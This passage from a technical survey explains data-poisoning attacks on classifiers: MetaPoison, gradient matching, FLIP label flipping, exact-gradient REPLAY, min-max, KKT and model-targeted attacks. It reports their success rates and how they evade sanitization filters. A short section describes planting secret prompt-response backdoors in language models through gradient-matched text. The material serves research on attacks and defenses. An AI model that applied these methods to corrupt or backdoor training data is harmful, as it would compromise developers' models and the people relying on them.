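The attack nonetheless worked well on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam and ransomware detectors on 100 examples each and added up to 20 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example started as a copy of a training example with its label flipped. They unrolled between 80 and 200 steps, depending on the model. On spam, when the attacker controlled 15 percent of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30 percent for two linear classifiers and 25 percent for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

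They also extended poisoning to problems with more than two classes, where an attacker can aim for specific kinds of error. An attack with 60 unrolled steps and less than 6 percent poison almost doubled the overall error rate of a logistic regression that recognized all ten handwritten digits. A separate attack, meant to make the model misclassify 8s as 3s, used less than 4 percent poison and raised the error rate on 8s from about 20 to 50 percent, while barely affecting the other digits.

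In the paper's one experiment on a deep network, the attack largely failed. The network had more than 450,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images to tell three digits apart. Ten poisoned images increased its error slightly, but not significantly. The same number raised a logistic regression's error from 2 to 4.3 percent. Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously concluded that deep networks might be more resilient.

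### MetaPoison: two steps in many networks

Training a deep network starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order that an attacker cannot predict, so a derivative computed through one run may be useless for the next. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, argued that computing the derivative more exactly makes this problem worse, because the poison then fits the details of a single run. They unrolled only two training steps and averaged over many networks.

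MetaPoison is a targeted attack. The attacker picks one test image, such as a photograph of a bird, and wants the trained network to call it a dog. They may alter existing dog photographs in the training set, too slightly for people to notice, and must leave the labels correct. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be a loss that is low when the network gives the chosen image $x_{\text{tar}}$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker solves

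$$\min_{X_p}\; \frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_{\text{tar}}, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta_m^{+2}(X_p)\big)$$

where $\theta_m^{+2}(X_p)$ is network $m$ after two more training steps on data that include the poison $X_p$. The 24 networks are at different stages of training. After each adjustment of the poison, the attacker trains every network for one more pass through the data, and restarts from new random parameters any network that has finished. The poison must then work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

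Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered 1 percent of the 50,000 training images and trained new networks from scratch. Between 40 and 90 percent of these networks gave the target image the label the attacker chose, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Each attack targeted a single image, and one extra mistake among 10,000 test images lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 points. Accuracy remained essentially unchanged at this amount of poison.

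Averaging over networks mattered more than long unrolling. Poison made with a single network was ineffective, and restarting the networks raised the success rate from 51 to 60 percent. One unrolled step was too few, but two to nine steps gave about the same result, and twelve did slightly better. Two steps suffice because the poison's small effect accumulates over thousands of training steps, so it does not have to change the prediction within two. The average adversarial loss two steps ahead never fell far enough for the network to misclassify the image.

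Huang and colleagues also tried an indiscriminate version of the attack, which aimed to raise the average loss on many test images. It added only a few percentage points of error. They suggest that targeting so many images puts too many constraints on the poison.

### Gradient matching

With a single unrolled step, the calculation becomes much simpler. Let $g_p$ be the training gradient on the poisoned images. A small step against it changes the attacker's loss by approximately

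$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g_p) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top g_p$$

The loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this into an attack called gradient matching. It takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and changes the poisoned images to minimize

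$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top g_p}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the attack matches their directions and ignores their lengths, which vary greatly during training. The developer then trains on the altered dog images in the normal way, and each step that fits them also moves the model toward labeling the bird "dog".

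Geiping and colleagues proved that gradient descent lowers the attacker's loss at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Continued alignment is the strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of parameters. When they measured the average alignment, it stayed positive throughout training in a network trained on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase in one trained on clean data.

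This is another targeted attack with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images altered by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, it succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, compared with 42.5 percent for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, it succeeded 80 percent of the time with 0.05 percent of the images altered by at most 8 levels.

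Developers often crop, shift and mirror images at random during training, which can disrupt a poison's carefully placed pixels. The success rate of Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 100 to 32.5 percent when they made the poison without accounting for these changes. It recovered to 91 percent when they applied the same random changes while making the poison.

Attack success varies widely between targets, which average rates hide. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports 900 gradient-matching attacks, each trying to make a network assign one of nine wrong labels to one of 100 airplane images. Each attack was tested on eight retrained networks, and the average success rate was 79 percent. But 59 percent of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, and 17 percent succeeded on less than 40 percent of them. Images that a clean network classified correctly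 throughout training were the hardest to attack. For some wrong labels, attacks on these images succeeded only 47 percent of the time.

### Matching a recorded run with flipped labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, considered an attacker who can change labels but not images, such as a group of paid annotators. Their backdoor attack, FLIP, aims to make the network classify trucks normally but mistake a truck for a deer when its photograph contains a faint pattern. No training image contains the pattern, so the network must learn to respond to it from the labels alone.

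The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using images that do contain the pattern, and records its parameters and the batch of examples at each step. This recorded run is the one to imitate. From a recorded point $\theta_k$, the attacker then takes two separate training steps. One uses the original batch and leads to the next recorded point, $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same images without the pattern and with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimize

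$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

and repeats this from other recorded points. If the loss were zero at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. Dividing by the length of the recorded step prevents the large early updates from dominating.

During this process, each label is a set of probabilities over the classes. At the end, the attacker flips the labels for which a wrong class's probability most exceeds the right class's. The attacker needs to differentiate only one training step, because the recorded run provides the information about the others.

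After an attacker flipped 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4 percent of trucks with a wavy pattern. Its accuracy on normal images fell from 92.4 to 90.7 percent. Two simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip needed about ten times as many flips. When the trigger was three altered pixels instead of the wavy pattern, 1,000 flips succeeded only 21 percent of the time.

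### Exact gradients through the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2025 that deep networks had seemed to resist indiscriminate poisoning for several years partly because these earlier attacks were weak. They computed exact gradients through entire training runs and used them to lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 percent by replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training examples. Under the same limits on pixel values, gradient canceling, which steers training toward a chosen bad model, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

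The REPLAY algorithm solves the memory problem by saving the training state at only a few points. When the backward pass needs a state in between, REPLAY reruns training from the nearest earlier save, so it doesn't have to reverse any updates. It does this recursively, splitting each stretch of training into $k$ parts. For $T$ steps, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states and repeats the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ full training runs. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 steps, that means about 40 stored states and five runs.

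Exact gradients for standard training procedures were often infinite, and otherwise of little use, because a small change in the data could change the outcome of training erratically. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the network to respond more smoothly. They replaced max pooling with average pooling, moved the normalization layers, and divided the final layer's output by ten. They also started from new random parameters and reshuffled the data before each update of the poison, to avoid tailoring the poison to a single run.

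A real attacker cannot make the developer adopt these modifications. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard version of the network on the same poison, accuracy still fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent. That is a substantial loss from poisoning 2.5 percent of the training data, but the result comes from one data set and a network trained for only 12 passes through the data. The attacker could also change the labels of the replaced examples, which MetaPoison and gradient matching do not assume.

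### Language models and other recent applications

Text is harder to adjust by gradients because it consists of discrete tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts gradient matching to text. The attacker wants a model to learn to give a secret response to a secret prompt, with neither appearing in its training data. To write the poisoned text, the attacker treats each position as a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusts the weights until the text's training gradient resembles that of the secret pair, and then samples ordinary tokens from the mixtures. The owner of a data set could also use the method to detect whether somebody has trained a model on it.

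*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) used exact gradients to train a text generator instead of editing texts directly. The generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and another language model trained on the paraphrases. The generator's reward for each paraphrase came from the gradient, which showed how much that paraphrase had moved the second model toward a chosen goal.

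One goal was to write the number 67, as a pattern of 42 pixels, into the signs of the changes to the second model's weights. Thrush and colleagues computed gradients through 1, 8 and 96 training steps, and only the 96-step version produced the pattern perfectly, on its second attempt. Across the experiments, the number of steps was only weakly related to success. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, had a clearer effect. Gradients computed through plain gradient descent failed, while those through Adam, which is common for language models, worked even with a single step.

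Gradient matching is also one stage of attacks on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. These attacks face an extra constraint because, in recorded experience, the state that ends one transition also begins the next. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the attack on a simulated walking robot became weaker when altered states had to match in both places. Tables of personal records can have similar constraints, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts.

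### Memory, computation and unknown architectures

The methods differ most in how much of the training run they differentiate, which largely determines what they must store.

| Attack | Aim | Steps differentiated | What the attacker stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient optimization | Errors overall, or of a chosen kind | 60–200 in the experiments | Current parameters only |
| MetaPoison | One chosen image | 2 | 24 networks and two unrolled steps |
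| Gradient matching | One chosen image | 1, approximately | One trained network |
| FLIP | Backdoor | 1 | Recorded runs, 50 in the main tests |
| REPLAY | Errors overall | The entire run | States in proportion to $\log T$ |

MetaPoison took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to make 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 500 GPU-days for ImageNet, whereas gradient matching needed less than four GPU-hours. Gradient matching is faster because it processes only the poisoned images and can use a published pretrained network. REPLAY requires several training runs for each update of the poison, and differentiating a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

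In all these attacks, an attacker who does not know the developer's model has to make the poison using a substitute model. In the 2017 experiments, poison made for one linear classifier harmed another almost as much as its original target, but it did less damage to the small neural network. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the deep network. MetaPoison transferred better. Images made with a 20-layer ResNet succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on two other architectures, though images made with one of those architectures, VGG13, did much worse on the ResNet.

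For gradient matching, the attacker's choice of stand-in made a large difference. These success rates are for CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the images altered by at most 8 brightness levels:

| Networks used to make the poison | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more stand-in networks of the same kind did not improve the attack on VGG11, which has a dissimilar architecture, but including VGG11's architecture among the stand-ins raised the attack's success rate from 8 to 35 percent. An attacker can therefore prepare for several likely architectures at once.

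Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15 percent of the time when at least 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Gradient matching, with 0.1 percent of ImageNet poisoned, made the attacker's chosen label the top prediction in one of five runs and one of the top five predictions in every run.

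FLIP's labels transferred well between similar networks. With 1,500 flips designed for a 32-layer ResNet, the trigger worked 98 percent of the time on an 18-layer ResNet. It worked 40 percent of the time when the developer retrained the last layer of a large vision transformer, which has a very different design. Jha and colleagues found that the attack depended more on knowing the training images than on knowing the architecture, the starting parameters or the order of the examples.

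## Attacks posed as a game, and attacks that aim at chosen parameters

The gradient attacks described so far must compute how the trained model responds to each change in the poison. An attacker can avoid this by simplifying the objective into a game in which attacker and lender try to move a single quantity in opposite directions. Alternatively, the attacker can first choose the parameters that training should produce, then search for records that lead to them. Both approaches have guarantees for convex losses, but the guarantees do not cover test accuracy.

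### The min-max attack

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how much damage any attacker could do to a developer who removes outliers and then trains by ERM. The attacker may add any $\varepsilon n$ records from $F$, the set of records that the outlier filter accepts.

The first step is to measure the damage by the average loss on the clean training data, which is close to the loss on future applicants if the data set is large and the model does not overfit. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned records can only raise this average:

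$$\frac{1}{n}L(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}L(\hat\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;=\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

The equality holds because the lender picks $\hat\theta$ to minimize this sum. The equality leaves out the filter's removal of a few clean records, which Steinhardt and colleagues assume has little effect on the model. The game is zero-sum because the attacker now maximizes the same quantity that the lender minimizes.

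The next step is to swap the order of play. If the lender has to commit to parameters first, the attacker can respond to them, so the swap can only favor the attacker:

$$\max_{D_p \subset F}\,\min_\theta\, \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_\theta\, U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Against fixed parameters, the attacker's best response is $\varepsilon n$ copies of whichever allowed record has the highest loss. If the loss is convex, so is $U$, and gradient descent can minimize it. The algorithm repeats three steps $\varepsilon n$ times:

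1. Find the allowed record with the highest loss under the current parameters.
2. Add it to the poison.
3. Take one gradient step on $U$, using the gradient of the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of the new record's loss.

The attacker never retrains the model to convergence or differentiates through its training. For a linear SVM, the first step is also simple, because the loss on a record inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary is linear in its features. The algorithm produces a set of poisoned records, and the lowest value of $U$ found during the run gives a limit on what any other set could achieve.

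### Regret

The guarantee comes from online learning, which studies learners that must choose parameters before seeing each new record. Let $T = \varepsilon n$, and let $f_t(\theta)$ be the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on the $t$-th poisoned record. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_{t-1}) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta)$$

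Now divide by $T$. Each poisoned record was the worst possible one for the parameters at the time, so $f_t(\theta_{t-1}) = U(\theta_{t-1})$, and the average of these values is at least $\min_\theta U(\theta)$. The second term becomes $\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)/n$, which is the value of the simplified objective that the collected poison achieves. Therefore

$$\min_\theta U(\theta) - \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}$$

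No attack can exceed $\min_\theta U(\theta)$, so the collected poison falls short of the best attack by at most the average regret. With suitable step sizes, the regret of gradient descent grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 poisoned records, the bound on the shortfall is a tenth of what it is with 100.

### What "optimal" means here

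The attack is nearly optimal for the simplified objective, which includes the loss on the poison. A record can have a high loss without affecting the model. In the earlier least-squares example, the model fits $y = \theta x$ to the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the attacker may add one point with $x$ between 0 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 3.

| Poisoned point | Trained $\theta$ | Loss on the clean points | Loss on the poison | Total |
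|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.333 | 1.111 | 1.389 | 2.5 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The best attack on the simplified objective is the point (0, 3), but it does no harm because every line through the origin has the same error at that point.

The upper limit $\min_\theta U(\theta)$ is still useful to a defender because it also bounds the average clean loss under any attack within $F$. If the limit is high, the data set may or may not be vulnerable, and the defender has to train on the collected poison to find out. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, an exact search for the worst record and a set $F$ that the attacker cannot influence.

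Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on linear SVMs. The filter removed records that were too far from the average of their class, or too far from it along the line joining the two class averages. On MNIST-1-7 (13,007 training images of 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (the 1,800 dog and fish images from Koh and Liang's experiment), even this simple filter kept the damage small if the defender computed the averages from clean data. The defender usually has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the attacker can shift the averages so that more harmful records pass the filter. MNIST-1-7 was much less secure when the averages were computed from this mixture.

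Text was easier to poison. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, 3 percent poisoned data raised the test error from 12 to 23 percent. The upper limit on the damage was often close to the damage the attack did, which suggests that the simplified objective was a reasonable guide on these data. Chang and colleagues later adapted this attack to fair models by adding a term for the fairness gap.

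### Getting past the filters

The min-max attack is weak against a defender who inspects the training loss, because it adds the records with the highest losses. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks to evade loss-based filters and other common ones, including filters that look for records far from their nearest neighbors or far from the main directions of variation in the data.

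All three attacks restrict the poison to records that the filters should accept, and place many of the poisoned records close together. This clustering helps the poison evade filters based on nearest neighbors, which flag isolated records. Concentrating the poison limits the attacker little. For an SVM, poison that leads to a given model can usually be replaced by copies of just two distinct records, one in each class, without increasing the total number of poisoned records. This works because the gradient of the SVM's loss on a record that counts toward training is linear in the record's features, so replacing the poisoned records in a class with copies of their average leaves the total gradient unchanged.

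The influence attack follows the implicit gradient of the test loss and moves the poison back into the accepted region after each step. The other two attacks begin with decoy parameters, which define a bad model that the attacker wants the developer to end up with. The attacker gets these parameters by training on clean data plus more label-flipped points than they could insert in the actual attack.

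The KKT attack looks for poison that makes the decoy parameters $\theta^*$ satisfy the optimality conditions of training. Leaving out regularization, the condition is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*; D_c) + \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*; D_p) = 0$$

Because $\theta^*$ is fixed, the attacker computes the first term once and then solves for the poison without training a model during the optimization. For an SVM with two distinct poisoned records, the search is convex once the attacker fixes the number of copies of each.

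The improved min-max attack still adds high-loss records, but only those with a low loss under the decoy parameters. If training ends near the decoy, the poisoned records will have a low loss, so a filter based on loss will keep them. This restriction also excludes points like (0, 3) in the example, which no model fits.

On the Enron spam data, where the SVM's error was 3 percent without poison, 3 percent poison had these effects:

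| Attack | Test error | How it chooses the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Gradient ascent on the test loss |
| KKT | 22.5% | Cancels the clean gradient at the decoy parameters |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | Highest current loss, among records that the decoy fits well |

On IMDB, the error rose from 12 to 29 percent, six points more than the original min-max attack achieved with the same amount of poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that the attacks were weaker when the attacker did not know the test data, so the Enron figures apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

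### Converging on a target model

An attacker who uses decoy parameters first chooses a bad model, then searches for data that produces it. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) builds a general attack on these two steps. The target can be a model that makes many mistakes overall or only in a particular subgroup, and the search is the same for either.

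In each round, the attacker trains a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poison so far. They then add the record on which the current model does worst relative to the target $\theta^*$:

$$(x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) = \arg\max_{x,\,y}\; \ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)$$

Once the target's loss is subtracted, a record no longer scores highly just because it has high loss under every model, as it can in the min-max attack. In the least-squares example with target $\theta^* = 0.333$, the point (0, 3) has the same loss under both models, so it scores zero. The point (2, −1) has the highest score, 3.11, and after one round of training with it the model reaches the target exactly.

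Suya and colleagues measure the distance to the target by the largest loss difference on any possible record, the same quantity that the attacker maximizes. They proved that after $T$ poisoned records some model in the sequence is within

$$\frac{\text{Regret}(T) + L(\theta^*; D_c) - L(\theta_c; D_c)}{\gamma\, T}$$

of the target, where $\theta_c$ is the model trained on clean data and $\gamma$ is a constant for the given target and task. With a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty on the weights, regret grows only as $\log T$, so the distance goes to zero. The formula also explains why attackers prefer targets that fit the clean data fairly well, since a smaller loss difference on the clean data means that less poison is needed.

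A related argument gives the minimum number of poisoned records needed to make the target model optimal. If another model has a lower loss on the clean data than the target, the poison must make up the difference, and each poisoned record can contribute at most the largest difference between the two models' losses on a single record. Suya and colleagues compute this minimum from the models they encounter during the attack.

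They tested subgroup attacks on Adult, a census data set in which the model predicts whether someone has a high income. The subgroups were clusters of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly. With 1,866 poisoned records ($\varepsilon \approx 0.12$), their attack lowered an SVM's accuracy on one cluster from 100 to 0.5 percent. The KKT attack lowered it to 15.4 percent with the same number of records. Producing the attacked model requires at least 1,667 poisoned records, so their attack used close to the minimum.

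The difference was larger for logistic regression. On another cluster, the new attack lowered accuracy to 0.5 percent, while the KKT attack, whose optimization is highly non-convex for the logistic loss, lowered it only to 95.8 percent. The two methods did about equally well in indiscriminate attacks on SVMs. On MNIST-1-7, it took 5,458 poisoned images, a ratio of 0.42, to lower accuracy from 98.9 to 90.2 percent, and the calculated minimum was about 3,850. On Dogfish, 169 poisoned images ($\varepsilon \approx 0.09$) lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 71.7 percent.

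The convergence theorem concerns the distance to a target that the attacker has already chosen. It does not help the attacker find the most damaging target, and Suya and colleagues used the label-flipping heuristic to choose theirs. Retraining in every round also takes time, although adding two copies of each chosen record roughly halved that time on MNIST-1-7 with little loss of effect. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) extends the approach to models of transportation systems. It uses semi-derivatives, which describe the effect of moving data in one direction and can exist where an ordinary derivative does not.

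### Which parameters an attacker can reach

No amount of effort helps if the target is unreachable at the attacker's poisoning ratio. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a target $\theta^*$ as reachable if the attacker can choose poison whose gradient cancels that of the clean data:

$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0$$

where $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients over the clean and poisoned records, both computed at $\theta^*$. For a convex loss this makes $\theta^*$ a minimum of the training loss. For a neural network it only makes $\theta^*$ a point where training could stop.

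With least squares, a single record can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so every target is reachable with any amount of poison if the attacker can use any feature and response values. Logistic regression is different. Write the labels as −1 and 1, and take the inner product of the condition with $\theta^*$. A poisoned record with $m = y\,\theta^{*\top}x$ then contributes $-m/(1 + e^m)$, which never falls below about −0.28. The clean data's contribution must not exceed what the poison can offset, so

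$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\Big\{\frac{\theta^{*\top} g_c}{0.28},\; 0\Big\}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the clean data would pull the target's weights back toward zero. Lu and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient if the features are unrestricted, apart from some degenerate cases. With more than two classes, or with a neural network, a similar threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient.

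The threshold depends on the size of the target's weights as well as on its accuracy. Suppose the data has one feature and every clean record has $yx = 1$. A target weight of −1 misclassifies every clean record and requires 2.6 poisoned records for each clean one. A weight of −0.1 also misclassifies every clean record, but less confidently, and requires only 0.19. However, the smaller weight requires the attacker to place the poison at $yx = -12.8$, far outside the clean data, rather than at −1.28.

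Lu and colleagues' attack, gradient canceling, starts with a random sample of clean records and adjusts their features by gradient descent to minimize $\|g_c + \varepsilon g_p\|^2$. It generalizes the KKT attack to other losses, and the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model while constructing the poison. The target parameters came from an earlier method that corrupts a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data.

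On MNIST, overwriting a logistic regression with the target parameters lowered its accuracy from 92.4 to 21.5 percent. The threshold for that target was $\varepsilon = 1.15$, meaning more poison than clean data. At that ratio, gradient canceling achieved nearly the full effect, lowering accuracy by 69.7 points, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the drop was already 63.8 points. Training can end exactly at the target only if the poison ratio reaches the threshold, but an attacker can do most of the intended damage below it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* later used target parameters to estimate how hard it is to make a model misclassify a particular test example.

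### Neural networks

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had earlier tried untargeted attacks on networks. They treated the original bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker (the leader) moves first and the developer (the follower) responds. The attacker's objective is the loss on validation data, so the game is not zero-sum and the loss on the poisoned points does not count toward that objective.

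The attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), uses the same formula as the implicit gradient but does not wait for training to converge. By default, the developer's model takes 20 gradient steps for each attack step. Instead of editing each image separately, the attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones with the same labels, so poisoning more images adds no time to the attack.

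These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The first three models were trained on MNIST and the last on CIFAR-10. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Min-max | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient canceling | Gradient canceling, pixels capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
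| Three-layer network | 98.0% | −0.03 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.0% | – | – | 5.5 | 13.7 | – |

The min-max attack had no effect on the networks, probably because a flexible model can fit high-loss records without changing its predictions elsewhere. TGDA was more effective, and on the convolutional network it took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for back-gradient optimization. On ResNet-18, TGDA lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while an indiscriminate version of MetaPoison lowered it by 2.1.

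The larger effect of gradient canceling suggests that networks had looked robust partly because earlier attacks were poor. But much of its advantage came from pixel values outside the normal range. Limiting them to the range of the clean data roughly halved the damage on MNIST. This may help explain why Engstrom and colleagues, who limited pixel values, found that gradient canceling barely affected a CIFAR-10 network.

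Filtering also helped less as the amount of poison grew. Sever, a defense that removes training records with unusual gradients, recovered 10 of the 23 points that logistic regression lost at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, but only 4 of the 64 it lost at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

In the 2022 experiments, 3 percent poison did less damage as the training set grew, both with Biggio and colleagues' SVM attack and with back-gradient optimization. Results from training sets of 100 or 1,000 images may therefore exaggerate the risk to larger sets.

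### How the families compare

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the model's type and loss. The last column lists what else each attack needs.

| Attack | What the attacker differentiates | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What else the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit gradient | The trained parameters, through the inverse Hessian | Smooth loss; training converged to a unique minimum | None on the distance from the best attack | Penalties and other training settings |
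| Trajectory-based | One or more training steps | Smooth updates | None for indiscriminate damage | The optimizer, and sometimes the starting parameters |
| Min-max | The loss, with respect to the parameters only | Convex loss; exact search for the worst record | Within the average regret of the best attack on the simplified objective | Which records the filter accepts |
| KKT | The training loss at the decoy parameters | A loss that depends on the margin, ideally the SVM's | None on the amount of poison needed | Decoy parameters and the filters |
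| Suya and colleagues | Nothing through training; the model is retrained each round | Convex loss with a suitable penalty | Convergence to any attainable target | A target and the training procedure |
| Gradient canceling | The training gradient at the target, with respect to the poison | Smooth loss | A minimum poisoning ratio for reaching the target, exact only for some linear models | A target |
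| TGDA | The current parameters, through the inverse Hessian | Smooth loss; partial retraining is enough | None | The training procedure |

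## How much damage poisoning does to unconstrained models

With 3 percent poison, the strongest known attacks raise a linear classifier's error rate by about 2 percentage points on some data sets and by more than 30 on others. Researchers therefore need an unconstrained model trained on the same data and attacked in the same way to judge whether a fairness constraint makes a model more vulnerable. They can't rely on figures from separate papers for this comparison, because experimental choices that seem minor can change the result severalfold.

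### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers, first in settings close to the original ones and then changing one factor at a time, such as the architecture or the size of the training set. The attacks aim to make a network misclassify one chosen image, or any image of a certain class that carries a trigger, so the results do not measure overall accuracy loss. But studies of indiscriminate attacks also differ from one another in these factors.

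One of the four, feature collision, alters training images until the network's internal features for them nearly match those of the target image. It succeeded 92 percent of the time in its original setting, but only 51 percent once training included random crops and flips, which are standard practice. When the target image was mirrored, the rate was 7 percent. The success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69 to 18 percent when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of an older, less common design.

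Some of the original experiments were also very small. The original evaluation of the hidden-trigger attack used ten trials with randomly chosen classes, so a success rate of 50 percent would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials, which reduces the standard error to 5 points.

An attacker's budget is usually stated as the poisoned share of the training data, but this can make results hard to compare across training sets of different sizes. With the share fixed at 1 percent, changing the size of the training set changed success rates without a consistent trend and reversed the ranking of two attacks.

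They then built a common benchmark in which every attack has the same randomly chosen targets and may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In the transfer tests, the developer takes a network trained on other images, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other tests, the developer trains a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

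| Attack | Success in its original setting | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Gradient matching did much better than these when networks were trained from scratch, at 26 percent. The benchmark averages over three architectures, of which the attacker knows one. Geiping and colleagues' results for the same three, with changes of 8 levels and poison made on a single ResNet-18, average about 30 percent, so the two studies agree when the settings match. Geiping and colleagues also reported 90 percent, but for that result they allowed changes of 16 levels and assumed the attacker knew the architecture.

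### Why some data sets resist every known attack

Differences between data sets remain even when the settings are the same. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks against linear models with no defense. On any one data set, the four attacks usually did about equally well. Across data sets, the damage varied more than tenfold. These are the results of the strongest attack on an SVM at $\varepsilon = 0.03$:

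| Data set | Error without poison | Increase in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size of allowed region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

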